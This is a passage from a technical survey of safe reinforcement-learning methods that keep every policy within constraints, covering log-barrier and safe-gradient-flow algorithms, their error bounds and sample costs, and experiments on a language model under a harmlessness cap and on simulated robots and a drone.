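The proofs in both analyses of LB-SGD assume that near the boundary, some direction always widens all the small margins at once, at a rate of at least $\ell$. This condition could fail for an assistant with two caps, one on harmful answers and one on refusals of harmless requests, if it can lower either rate only by raising the other. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example without the condition in which the margin falls to the order of $e^{-1/\eta}$, which is about two billionths for $\eta = 0.05$.

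With the condition, every margin stays above $c\eta$ with high probability, for a constant $c$ that depends on the problem. For the method described next, Chen and colleagues derive

$$c = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{\ell}{18\,K L_V}\right)^{K},$$

where $L_V$ is an upper bound on the slope of every expected reward and cost. Since $\ell$ cannot exceed $L_V$, the floor is at most $0.083\,\eta$ with one constraint, $0.0012\,\eta$ with two and $0.0000095\,\eta$ with three.

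The exponential decline arises because, when several margins are small, a step that widens one may narrow another. The proof shows only that the product of the small margins doesn't fall, and a product can stay the same while one margin grows tenfold and another shrinks to a tenth. Each added constraint makes the worst case for any single margin much worse. In practice, the margins can be far wider than this lower bound, as the experiments below show, but the theorem's sample sizes have to cover the worst case.

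### Replacing numerical scores with human judgments

LB-SGD needs numerical rewards and costs. In ZO-LBPG (zeroth-order log-barrier policy gradient), Chen and colleagues replace them with yes-or-no answers from people. Their definition of safe exploration is also stricter, because it requires even the policies run only to collect data to satisfy the constraints.

To measure a margin, the method samples responses from the current model and asks a panel of evaluators whether each one is acceptable. It assumes that the chance of a "yes" is a known function, such as the logistic, of how far the response's harmlessness score lies above the threshold. With the logistic function, if 75% of the panel accept a response, its estimated score is $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.1$ above the threshold. The estimated margin is the average of these distances over all sampled responses. As in Safe RLHF, the limit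 applies only to the average score.

When a panel is unanimous, the formula puts the score infinitely far from the threshold. Earlier methods avoid this by cutting off extreme percentages before applying the formula. Chen and colleagues instead extend the formula as a straight line beyond the range that true scores can produce. They show that with $M$ evaluators on a panel, the bias then shrinks in proportion to $1/M$, whereas the bound for cutting off shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt M$.

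ZO-LBPG then subtracts a confidence width from the estimated margin and uses the result in the barrier gradient and the step size. If the result is too low, the barrier gradient is larger and the step is shorter, so the error reduces reward but not safety.

The gradients come from comparisons. For each of $N$ pairs, the method shifts the model's $p$ trainable parameters by a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $v_n$. The original and the shifted model answer the same prompt, and evaluators say which answer is more helpful and which is more harmless. If $\hat x_n$ is the difference in scores inferred from the panel's answers, the gradient estimate is

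$$\hat g = \frac{p}{\mu}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat x_n\, v_n.$$

Such methods are called "zeroth-order" because they don't require computing derivatives. But the factor $p/\mu$ multiplies every error in $\hat x_n$. With eight parameters and $\mu = 0.1$, this factor is 80, so the variance of $\hat x_n$ is multiplied by 6,400.

Much of that variance would come from random sampling, since the same model can give both a good and a bad answer to one prompt. ZO-LBPG therefore gives both models in a pair the same random seed. Their answers then match until the models sample different tokens, and when the shift is small they often match to the end. The expected squared difference in scores is at most proportional to $\mu$. With separate seeds, it would stay large even if the two models were identical.

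Each pair also gets its own random direction, whereas some earlier methods used one direction for all the pairs in an update. Pairs that share a direction measure the slope only along that direction, however many pairs there are. Even with noiseless answers and a tiny shift, the estimate's average squared error would be $p-1$ times the squared length of the true gradient. Using $N$ directions reduces that factor to $(p-1)/N$. For eight parameters, one direction gives a typical error 2.6 times as long as the gradient, and 512 directions reduce it to 12% of the gradient's length. A one-direction estimate is still right on average over many updates, which is enough for convergence but not enough to show that a particular update is safe.

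The shifted models must also be feasible, so $\mu$ must be small compared with the margin. Suppose $\mu$ is chosen suitably and each update's estimates are all accurate with probability at least $1-\delta$. Then, by the theorem, with probability at least $1-T\delta$, every iterate throughout $T$ updates keeps a margin of at least $c\eta$ and every shifted model keeps a margin of at least $c\eta/2$. The step size follows the same rule as in LB-SGD.

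### Why margins need more accuracy than gradients

The barrier gradient contains the ratio $\eta\,\nabla J_{C_i}/m_i$. An error in the numerator is multiplied by $\eta/m_i$. An error in the margin goes through a division, and

$$\frac{1}{\hat m_i} - \frac{1}{m_i} = \frac{m_i - \hat m_i}{m_i\,\hat m_i} \approx \frac{m_i - \hat m_i}{m_i^2},$$

so it is multiplied by about $\eta/m_i^2$ and by the length of the cost gradient. For the assistant with $\eta = 0.1$ and a cost gradient of length 1, the factors are:

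| Margin (points) | Factor for a gradient error, $\eta/m$ | Factor for a margin error, $\eta/m^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 250 |

Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound on the whole error. Let $w_g$ be the largest error in any of the estimated gradients and $w_c$ the largest error in any estimated margin. If $w_c$ is at most an eighth of the smallest margin, then

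$$\|\hat g_B - \nabla B_\eta\| \;\le\; w_g\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{4\eta}{3m_i}\right) + \sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{8\eta L_V w_c}{3m_i^2}.$$

The guaranteed floor on the margins is proportional to $\eta$. At that floor, $\eta/m_i$ is constant and $\eta/m_i^2$ is proportional to $1/\eta$. The proof requires a total error below $\eta/4$, so errors in the gradients must be at most proportional to $\eta$, and errors in the margins at most proportional to $\eta^2$. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the number of responses needed to measure the margins grows as $1/\eta^4$. The same reasoning explains why the sample size in Ni and Kamgarpour's analysis grows with the inverse fourth power of the margin.

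If a company halves $\eta$ to get closer to the best feasible reward, ZO-LBPG therefore needs about 16 times as many responses per update to measure the margins, four times as many evaluators per response, and about eight times as many pairs to estimate the gradients. Margins are easier to measure than gradients because they require only acceptable-or-not judgments of ordinary responses. The number of responses they require also lacks the factor $p/\mu$, so it doesn't depend on how many parameters the model has.

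### The synthetic task

Chen and colleagues first tested ZO-LBPG on a random CMDP with six states, three actions, 18 policy parameters and three harmlessness constraints. They made reward and harmlessness conflict, so that the best unconstrained policy breaks all three limits and the best feasible policy is exactly at all three. The starting policy chose actions at random and had margins of 0.52, 0.40 and 0.26.

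The baseline was the Lagrangian (primal-dual) method by Liu, Kline and Wei, which also learns from human judgments but guarantees feasibility only on average. Simulated evaluators answered the questions. In the low-noise setting, each update used 1,024 pairs and panels of 64, with 2,048 responses for ZO-LBPG's margins. In the high-noise setting, each update used 256 pairs, panels of 8 and 512 responses. Each method ran for 2,000 updates with ten random seeds.

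| Method and noise | Infeasible iterates | Worst margin of an iterate | Worst margin of a shifted policy | Final shortfall in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, low | 66.6% | −0.118 | −0.192 | 0.08 |
| Primal-dual, high | 68.9% | −0.179 | −0.242 | 0.18 |
| ZO-LBPG, low | 0% | +0.081 | +0.052 | 0.58 |
| ZO-LBPG, high | 0% | +0.127 | +0.048 | 0.93 |

More noise made the baseline's worst violation about 50% larger but raised the share of infeasible iterates by only 2.3 percentage points. Most crossings therefore probably come from the multiplier's delayed reaction, which would cause them even with exact measurements, and noise mainly makes them larger. A further run supports this: when the baseline also used paired rollouts with a shared seed to reduce gradient noise, its share of infeasible iterates fell only to 64.1%.

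Step sizes seem to matter more than noise. When Chen and colleagues tuned the baseline, between 33% and 83% of iterates were infeasible, depending on the setting. They chose the setting whose average margin was closest to zero in the second half of training, so the baseline behaved roughly as expected from its theory. An iterate counts as infeasible if it breaks any of the three limits, so a high share is more likely than with a single limit. The comparison of depths is less certain than the comparison of frequencies because it uses only one extreme value from 20,000 iterates at each noise level.

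Noise reduced ZO-LBPG's reward, but every iterate stayed feasible. The random starting policy earned 1.44 less than the best feasible policy. ZO-LBPG closed about 60% of that gap with low noise and 35% with high noise, while the baseline closed 94% and 87%, partly by using infeasible policies. The barrier accounts for little of ZO-LBPG's remaining shortfall. With three constraints and $\eta = 0.05$, a policy at which the exact barrier gradient is zero would be at most 0.15 below the optimum. The rest comes mainly from estimation error and the short steps that this error makes necessary. Doubling the number of pairs reduced the low-noise shortfall from 0.58 to 0.48, and giving up the shared seeds raised it to 0.65. Every iterate remained feasible after either change.

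The worst margin of 0.081 is more than 100,000 times the guaranteed floor, which is at most 0.0000005 for three constraints and $\eta = 0.05$. However, the experiment didn't use the theorem's worst-case constants. It set the smoothness constant $M$ to 0.5, five times the largest curvature measured along the runs, while the theory's formula would give 89 if both bounds on the policy's derivatives were 1. It also used confidence widths of about 2.5 observed standard errors instead of the proven bounds. Such shortcuts are probably unavoidable, because the proven constants would make the steps far too short. But the method then stays safe only if the measured curvature is representative, and a developer who starts training a new model has no earlier runs to measure it from.

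### The language-model task

The second test used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open three-billion-parameter language model, and prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related questions. Chen and colleagues froze the model's weights and trained only eight numbers in a small LoRA-style adapter, two for each of four weight matrices. In each pair, one number shifts the model's internal activations along the typical difference between unsafe and safe responses, and the other shifts them along the typical difference between more and less helpful ones. When they took the adapter's directions from the model's weights instead, changing the eight numbers altered almost every response but hardly affected average helpfulness or harmlessness.

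The reward and cost models from Safe RLHF scored each response, and the scores were converted to scales from 0 to 5. The harmlessness score had to average at least 2.25. Simulated panels of 256 evaluators gave noisy answers based on these scores, and the learning algorithms had no direct access to the scores themselves. Each method ran for 300 updates with three seeds, and an unconstrained version ran once for comparison.

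| Method | Iterates with a negative measured margin | Worst measured margin | Average helpfulness, last 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-LBPG | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |
| No constraint | 91.7% | −1.03 | 3.52 |

ZO-LBPG raised helpfulness from 2.39 to 2.74. The baseline reached 2.94, but its feasible iterates averaged only 2.86, so some of its lead came from breaking the limit. Measurement error accounts for some of the baseline's 43.5% violation rate. If only margins at least two standard errors below zero count as violations, the baseline's rate falls to 31.3%, and ZO-LBPG's is still zero.

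ZO-LBPG's lowest measured margin was 0.025, only half a standard error above zero, so that measurement alone does not show that the iterate was feasible. The full set of measurements is more reassuring, because the margin started at 0.89 and settled near 0.17. With a standard error of about 0.05, the lowest of several hundred measurements around 0.17 should be close to 0.025 by chance. The evidence for the shifted models is weaker because each produced only one response per update, so the experiment could check only their average margin and could have missed individual violations.

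Most of the final margin of 0.17 was an allowance for measurement error, which limited the reward. The confidence width was 2.86 standard errors, or about 0.14, so the algorithm acted on a lower bound of only about 0.03. Four times as many responses would roughly halve that allowance and let the model move closer to the limit.

Each update of the method took about 524,000 simulated answers, with 256 evaluators for each of the 1,024 responses used for the margin and for each of the two questions asked about 512 pairs. A run of 300 updates took 157 million. No company could collect that many from people, so in practice a model would have to do the judging.

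Eight trainable parameters is also very few compared with ordinary LoRA adapters for models of this size, which often have millions. In the theory, the number of pairs per update grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so going from 8 to 800 would multiply it by a million. LB-SGD with ordinary policy gradients avoids this because its bound on the gradient error doesn't depend on the number of parameters, but it needs numerical rewards and costs.

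Both methods must also start from a policy known to be feasible with some margin. A developer might use an aligned reference model, but would first have to measure its margin on real user prompts.

The simulated evaluators were probably easier to learn from than real ones, because they answered independently and their answers followed exactly the logistic function that the algorithm inverts. Real annotators can miss the same problems, and the confidence width accounts only for random disagreement. ZO-LBPG could therefore compute a positive margin at every update while the true margin is negative.

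## Correcting each gradient step and keeping a safety margin

A log barrier changes the objective everywhere, so it restricts the policy even when the safety margin is wide. A gradient filter instead checks each proposed update without changing the objective. If an update would shrink the margin too quickly, the filter replaces it with the nearest update that would not.

### The nearest permitted direction

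Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, took the idea from control engineering, where a safety system overrides a controller's command only as far as it has to. With reward gradient $g_R$, cost gradient $g_C$ and margin $m = d - J_C$, their "safe gradient flow" moves the parameters in the direction

$$\xi = \arg\min_{\xi}\; \tfrac12\|\xi - g_R\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_C\cdot\xi \le \alpha m.$$

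The left side of the constraint is the rate at which the cost rises along $\xi$, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the policy may use up its margin. In continuous time, a margin that starts positive stays at or above $m(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so it never reaches zero. Outside the feasible set, $\alpha m$ is negative, so the cost has to fall and the violation decays exponentially at rate $\alpha$ or faster. As $\alpha$ grows, the flow approaches a cruder rule that leaves the gradient unchanged until the policy reaches the limit, then abruptly removes the part that points outwards.

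For one constraint, the solution takes a few lines. Setting the derivative of $\tfrac12\|\xi-g_R\|^2 + \lambda(g_C\cdot\xi - \alpha m)$ with respect to $\xi$ to zero gives $\xi = g_R - \lambda g_C$. If $g_R$ already satisfies the constraint, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise the constraint holds with equality, so $g_C\cdot g_R - \lambda\|g_C\|^2 = \alpha m$, and therefore

$$\xi = g_R - \frac{[\,g_C\cdot g_R - \alpha m\,]_+}{\|g_C\|^2}\; g_C.$$

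Suppose the chat assistant has two trainable numbers, with $g_R = (3, 1)$, $g_C = (1, 2)$ in percentage points per unit, and $\alpha = 10$. Following the unfiltered gradient raises the cost at a rate of $3\cdot1 + 1\cdot2 = 5$.

| Margin (points) | $\lambda$ | Direction $\xi$ | Rate of change in cost | Rate of change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 0 | (3.0, 1.0) | +5.0 | 10.0 |
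| 0.05 | 0.9 | (2.1, −0.8) | +0.5 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 1.0 | (2.0, −1.0) | 0 | 5.0 |
| −0.05 | 1.1 | (1.9, −1.2) | −0.5 | 4.5 |

At the limit, the assistant still gains reward at half the original speed, because the filter removes only the part of the gradient that raises the cost. The weight $\lambda$ acts as a Lagrange multiplier, and the filter, like CPO, recomputes it at every update.

Hao and colleagues' method also projects gradients, but it does so whenever reward and risk conflict. Each of these updates must lower the risk as well as raise the reward. The safe gradient flow, by contrast, lets the cost rise as long as some safety margin remains.

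### What the quadratic term adds

The flow's guarantee holds in continuous time. A real update has a finite step size $h$, and over a finite step the cost can curve upwards. To allow for this, the robust safe gradient flow adds a quadratic term to the constraint:

$$g_C\cdot\xi + \frac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2 \le \alpha m.$$

Long steps now have to lower the predicted cost by more. Putting this into the one-step bound for an $M$-smooth cost shows that the new margin $m'$ satisfies

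$$m' \;\ge\; (1-\alpha h)\,m + \frac{h}{2}(\beta - Mh)\|\xi\|^2.$$

With exact gradients, a feasible policy therefore stays feasible if $h < 1/\alpha$ and $h \le \beta/M$.

Completing the square in the new constraint shows that the permitted directions form a ball with centre $-g_C/\beta$ and squared radius $\|g_C\|^2/\beta^2 + 2\alpha m/\beta$. The filter leaves $g_R$ unchanged if it lies inside the ball and otherwise replaces it with the nearest point on the surface.

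Take the two-parameter assistant exactly at its limit, with $h = 0.05$ and $M = 10$:

| $\beta$ | Direction $\xi$ | Rate of change in reward | Largest change in cost over one step (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2.00, −1.00) | 5.0 | +0.063 |
| 0.5 | (1.16, −0.84) | 2.6 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.79, −0.66) | 1.7 | −0.013 |

Without the quadratic term, a step from the boundary can violate the constraint. The smallest $\beta$ that prevents this nearly halves the reward gain in this example. A larger $\beta$ reduces the gain further but leaves some room for errors in the estimates.

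### From exact gradients to sampled ones

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the flow into a learning algorithm, RL-SGF, which estimates the margin and both gradients from sampled episodes. Its update is the discrete filter with $\beta = 1$, and in closed form it is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \frac{h}{1+u}\,\big(g_R - u\,g_C\big).$$

This is a Lagrangian step with the filter's own multiplier $u$, which also shortens the step when it is large.

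They tested it in simulation on robots that had to reach a target without hitting five obstacles. One robot could move freely and started from a safe policy. The other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle and started from a random policy, which was usually unsafe. The table gives the share of policies during training whose estimated cost was within the limit, and the average return over the last 100 updates, where closer to zero is better.

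| Method | Free-moving: safe policies | Return | Wheeled: safe policies | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 0 | 26.68% | −53.0 | 2.17% | −60.5 |
| Primal-dual, multiplier starts at 4 | 85.37% | −55.5 | 83.28% | −60.7 |
| CPO | 99.88% | −41.3 | 99.72% | −61.5 |
| RL-SGF | 99.96% | −40.0 | 99.83% | −48.0 |

RL-SGF is only slightly safer than CPO. For the free-moving robot, the difference is about one policy in a run of 1,500. RL-SGF's advantage in return, seen with the wheeled robot, is much larger than its advantage in safety. With only 10 episodes per update, fewer than 0.4% of RL-SGF's policies were unsafe, and with 400 episodes none were.

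The theory behind RL-SGF requires enough episodes to make the next policy feasible with a chosen probability. That number depends on the estimated tolerance for error, which comes from the unused margin and the quadratic term. As the policy converges to an optimum on the boundary, both shrink to zero and the required number of episodes grows without limit. RL-SGF also computes the tolerance from the same episodes it uses for the estimates, although the tail bound in the proof strictly requires a tolerance fixed in advance.

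A second version, RSGF-RL, reuses old data, makes $\beta$ adjustable and allows several constraints (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow*). It reweights old samples by probability ratios, as most training pipelines do, but each of its weights is a product over all the actions in an episode, so it can vary enormously. If every action has a probability of at least 0.1, the worst-case bound on the weight of a 51-action episode is $10^{51}$. In a navigation test, reusing the previous policy's episodes with unclipped weights did about as well as using only new ones. Clipping the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2 made learning considerably faster, but it biases the estimates, and the safety theorem requires unbiased ones.

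### A bound on violations throughout training

In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) dropped the requirement that gradients be unbiased, so that RSGF-RL could use PPO's biased gradients. In exchange, they no longer guarantee that every policy is feasible, only that there is a bound on how far any policy can exceed the limit.

The proof starts from the inequality for the new margin and adds the estimation errors. Let $\hat m$ be the estimated margin and $e$ the length of the error in the cost gradient. The gradient error can raise the cost by up to $h\,e\,\|\xi\|$, which grows with the length of the step. The quadratic term grows with the square of that length, so it eventually wins:

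$$e\,\|\xi\| - \tfrac12(\beta - Mh)\|\xi\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{e^2}{2(\beta - Mh)}.$$

However long the step, the net damage is now bounded. The new margin satisfies

$$m' \;\ge\; (1-\alpha h)\,m - \alpha h\,|\hat m - m| - \frac{h\,e^2}{2(\beta-Mh)}.$$

Each update uses at most a fraction $\alpha h$ of the measured margin, so any error in the margin is also multiplied by $\alpha h$. With CPO, the entire error may pass into the next policy.

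Proposition 2 of the paper applies this inequality to $K$ updates. Let $\zeta$ be the largest bias in the estimated cost, $\tilde\zeta$ the largest bias in any coordinate of its gradient, and $p$ the number of parameters. A tolerance $\epsilon$ covers the random error in both estimates. If $h_{\max}$ is the largest step size, then with probability at least $1-K\delta$ every policy satisfies

$$J_C(\theta_t) - d \;\le\; \Pi_t\,\big(J_C(\theta_0) - d\big) + (1-\Pi_t)\,\bar c, \qquad \bar c = \zeta + \epsilon + \frac{(\sqrt p\,\tilde\zeta + \epsilon)^2}{2\alpha(\beta - M h_{\max})}.$$

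The factor $\Pi_t$ is the product of $(1-\alpha h_k)$ over all updates so far, so it starts at 1 and shrinks. A run that starts feasible never exceeds the limit by more than $\bar c$. If it starts infeasible, the initial violation fades, leaving a violation of at most $\bar c$. Errors from many updates don't accumulate beyond this level because the filter keeps pushing the policy back.

More rollouts (sampled trajectories) allow a smaller $\epsilon$ but don't change $\zeta$ or $\tilde\zeta$. The gradient bias is also multiplied by $\sqrt p$, so for a network with a million parameters, a bias of 0.001 in every coordinate gives a gradient error of length 1.

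### How many rollouts the bound requires

The number of rollouts per update has to be at least

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{2B^2\ln(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},\;\; \frac{2p\tilde B^2\ln(4p/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right\},$$

where $B$ bounds the cost estimate from a single rollout and $\tilde B$ bounds each coordinate of its gradient estimate. Suppose that both equal 1, that $\epsilon$ is 0.01 (one percentage point), and that the company wants 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, so $\delta = 0.00005$. Measuring the margin then takes about 226,000 rollouts per update, whatever the size of the model. The gradient needs many more:

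| Trainable parameters | Gradient tolerance 0.01 | Gradient tolerance 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.1 million | 86,000 |
| 1,000 | 364 million | 14.6 million |
| 1 million | 502 billion | 20 billion |

The requirement grows slightly faster than the number of parameters $p$ because the proof keeps each of the gradient's $p$ coordinates within $\epsilon/\sqrt p$ to keep the whole gradient within $\epsilon$. Ni and Kamgarpour avoid this growth by bounding the length of the whole gradient.

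The last column uses a looser tolerance for the gradient than for the margin. The theorem sets both to the same $\epsilon$, but its proof would also work with two different tolerances. The gradient error appears in $\bar c$ only as a square, so it can be larger without raising $\bar c$ much. With unbiased estimates, $\alpha = 1$, and $\beta - Mh_{\max} = 0.5$, raising the gradient tolerance from 0.01 to 0.05 increases $\bar c$ from 1.01 to 1.25 points and cuts the rollouts needed for the gradient by a factor of 25.

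### When the filter has no solution

A bad batch can leave the filter without any permitted direction. The ball is empty when its squared radius is negative, which happens when

$$\hat m < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \|\hat g_C\|^2 < 2\alpha\beta\,|\hat m|.$$

The policy then appears to be over the limit, and the estimated cost gradient is too small to reduce the cost as fast as the constraint requires. Noise can make either condition appear to hold when it does not.

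In this case RSGF-RL moves along $-\hat g_C/\beta$, the direction that lowers the estimated cost fastest. Like CPO's recovery step, this step ignores the reward, but it is small when the estimated gradient is small. Without the quadratic term, the filter would have a solution whenever the cost gradient is not zero, but that solution might be dangerous because dividing by a tiny $\|\hat g_C\|^2$ can produce an enormous step in a direction that is mostly noise.

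Proposition 2 assumes that the filter has a solution at every update, so its guarantee does not cover these fallback steps. The filter always has a solution when the estimated margin is zero or more, so fallback steps are needed only after a measured violation. If the cost gradient is steep, most measured violations will be too small to leave the ball without a solution.

### Tightening the limit in advance

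Mestres and colleagues note that a developer who wants exact feasibility can subtract $\bar c$ from the limit before training. The algorithm then aims for a cost of at most $d - \bar c$. Substituting this into the bound gives

$$J_C(\theta_t) - d \;\le\; \Pi_t\,\big(J_C(\theta_0) - d\big),$$

so a run that starts within the original limit stays within it, with the same probability and under the same assumptions.

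Tightening the cap by a small $\bar c$ lowers the best achievable reward by about $\lambda^*\bar c$, where $\lambda^*$ is the multiplier at the constrained optimum. In the earlier example where each percentage point of harmful responses is worth one unit of reward, a $\bar c$ of 1.01 points turns a 2% cap into a 0.99% cap and lowers the best achievable reward by about one unit. If $\bar c$ were above 2 points, the tightened cap would be negative and no policy could meet it. Reducing $\bar c$ to about 0.25 points would require roughly 16 times as many rollouts.

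Tightening can also correct for bias, but only if the developer knows how large the bias is. If a judge misses one harmful answer in ten, the developer can enforce a true limit of 2% by setting the measured limit to 1.8%. Because $\bar c$ covers the worst case, the policy will usually be more cautious than necessary.

### Humanoid and drone experiments

In the 2026 version of RSGF-RL, PPO takes its usual 20 small steps on a batch, and the filter treats their combined movement as the reward gradient. If this movement satisfies the constraint, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter replaces it and may halve the new step up to four times to limit the KL divergence.

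Mestres and colleagues trained policies in simulation and transferred them to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone without further training. The humanoid learned three tasks in ten-second episodes:

| Task | Safety condition |
|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, roll within 0.35 and pitch within 0.5 radians, centre of pressure between the feet's contact points |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high |
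| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high |

The safety measure was the share of episodes with at least one violation, over five random seeds. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than plain PPO and eventually reached a comparable reward. It also kept to the height limits in squatting and crawling, which PPO did not. In squatting, it beat CPO on both safety and performance, and it was safer than PPO-Lag with very similar performance. PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as RSGF-RL, but only with a suitable penalty weight, which varied widely between tasks.

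The drone had to fly to a target that moved every five seconds and stay at least 0.1 m from obstacles, some of which flew towards it. RSGF-RL matched the return of PPO with safety penalties and kept violations low throughout training. Larger penalties made PPO unstable. The real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena.

RSGF-RL has no penalty weight, and Mestres and colleagues report that its parameters needed little tuning for the drone. But $\alpha$ may still need adjusting for each task, since it was 0.1 for the drone and 0.00002 for the humanoid.

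They acknowledge that their experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions on rollouts and step sizes, that they have no tight estimate of the biases, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights between its hidden layers alone. With $\tilde B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, 95% confidence over its roughly 6,000 updates would take more than 80 billion rollouts per update. The experiment ran 4,096 simulations in parallel for about half a second per update. The cost estimate counts only costs within that half-second, which adds another bias.

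The tiny $\alpha$ weakens the bound further. With $\alpha = 0.00002$ and $\beta = 1$, the last term of $\bar c$ is at least 25,000 times the squared gradient error, so an error of 0.01 adds at least 2.5. The bound also guarantees only about a 6% reduction in an initial violation over the whole squatting run. This matters more for an untrained humanoid, which probably starts with many violations, than for an aligned model that already satisfies the constraints at the start.

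The constraint itself also guarantees less safety than intended. Mestres and colleagues wanted to keep the probability of any violation during an episode below 10% for the humanoid and 5% for the drone. Constraining that probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse, so they instead limited a cumulative penalty that rises at unsafe steps and falls slightly at safe ones. Without discounting, meeting this limit keeps the probability of a violation within the intended limit. But they used a discount factor of 0.99 because it worked better, and their proof then multiplies the permitted probability by a factor that grows with the length of the episode. For a 500-step humanoid episode, that factor is about 30, so the 10% limit becomes about 300% and guarantees nothing.

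## What zero violation costs in data and in assumptions

Staying inside the limit at every update takes more data than staying inside it on average. Data requirements are usually measured by sample complexity, the amount of data a method needs to find a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best feasible policy's. Theorists write it as a power of $1/\varepsilon$ and leave out constants and logarithms. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the data needed by four at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ and by 64 at $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

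### Published rates for each guarantee

Ni and Kamgarpour list seven policy-gradient methods by rate and guarantee, but other papers disagree with some of the entries. They give a rate of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ for PD-ANPG, a Lagrangian method with an average guarantee. Mondal and Aggarwal, in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, prove $\varepsilon^{-2}$, the best rate possible. Ni and Kamgarpour also list C-NPG-PDA, which tightens the limit to bring the average violation to zero, as needing no simulator. Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, say the same, but their sampling procedure takes a simulator as an input. They also credit PD-NAC with zero violation, whereas Ni and Kamgarpour list a violation of up to $\varepsilon$.

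The largest disagreement is over RPG-PD, the regularised method from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. Ni and Kamgarpour give $\varepsilon^{-14}$ for it, while Mondal and Aggarwal (2024) give $\varepsilon^{-6}$ in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*. Perhaps the lower figure is the number of policy updates and the higher one is the total number of samples drawn for them.

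The table also includes PDR-ANPG, from the same 2024 paper by Mondal and Aggarwal, and ZO-LBPG. Two further methods are "tabular", meaning they keep separate estimates for every state and action. They come from *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026). In the table, $p$ is the number of trainable parameters and $\zeta$ is the largest constraint margin that any policy can achieve.

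| Guarantee | Method | Policy class | Simulator | Data | Effect of halving $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation at most $\varepsilon$ | NPG-PD | Tabular | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4× |
| | PD-ANPG | General | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4× |
| | CRPO | Neural network | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64× |
| | PD-NAC | Tabular | No | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64× |
| Zero violation on average | C-NPG-PDA | General | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16× |
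| | Liu and colleagues | Tabular | No | $\varepsilon^{-2}\zeta^{-2}$ | 4× |
| Last iterate over by at most $\varepsilon$ | PDR-ANPG | General | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16× |
| Last iterate feasible | RPG-PD | Log-linear | Yes | $\varepsilon^{-14}$ or $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 16,384× or 64× |
| Every iterate feasible | LB-SGD | General | No | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | 64× |
| Every executed policy feasible | ZO-LBPG | General | No | $\varepsilon^{-6} + p^3\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32× to 64× |
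| | Li and colleagues | Tabular | No | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | 4× |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the methods rely on different assumptions. A simulator lets the learner restart from any state and try any action. For a chat assistant, the simulator would have to show how a user reacts to any answer at any point in a conversation. A simulator also removes most of the safety problem, since a harmful answer to a simulated user hurts nobody.

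Comparing rates only by their powers of $\varepsilon$ also leaves out other large factors. PD-ANPG's full rate includes $(1-\gamma)^{-7}$, which is $10^{14}$ for $\gamma = 0.99$. Mondal and Aggarwal note that Bai and colleagues first published a factor of $(1-\gamma)^{-6}$ for C-NPG-PDA and later corrected it to $(1-\gamma)^{-8}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that correction multiplies the data requirement by 10,000 without changing the entry in the table. Tabular rates also grow with the number of states times the number of actions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, so tabular methods cannot treat each answer as a separate action.

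Chen and colleagues point out that the leading term for ZO-LBPG, $\varepsilon^{-6}$, doesn't depend on the number of parameters, $p$. Ignoring constants, though, it is the larger term only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/p^3$, which is about 0.002 for the eight parameters in their language-model test and $10^{-18}$ for a million. The method also needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-8} + p^5\varepsilon^{-7}$ human answers.

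Ni and Kamgarpour report that keeping every iterate feasible takes $\varepsilon^{-2}$ times as many samples as C-NPG-PDA, or 100 times as many for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Compared with the corrected rate for PD-ANPG, the factor is 10,000. These factors compare the best proven rates for particular methods, and a better method might close the gap. Li and colleagues keep every executed policy feasible at a rate of $\varepsilon^{-2}$ in small problems, and no lower bound in these papers rules out the same rate for general policies. The $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate is also not unique to barrier methods. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) proves it for the last iterate of a penalty method, and its authors expect refinements to lower it.

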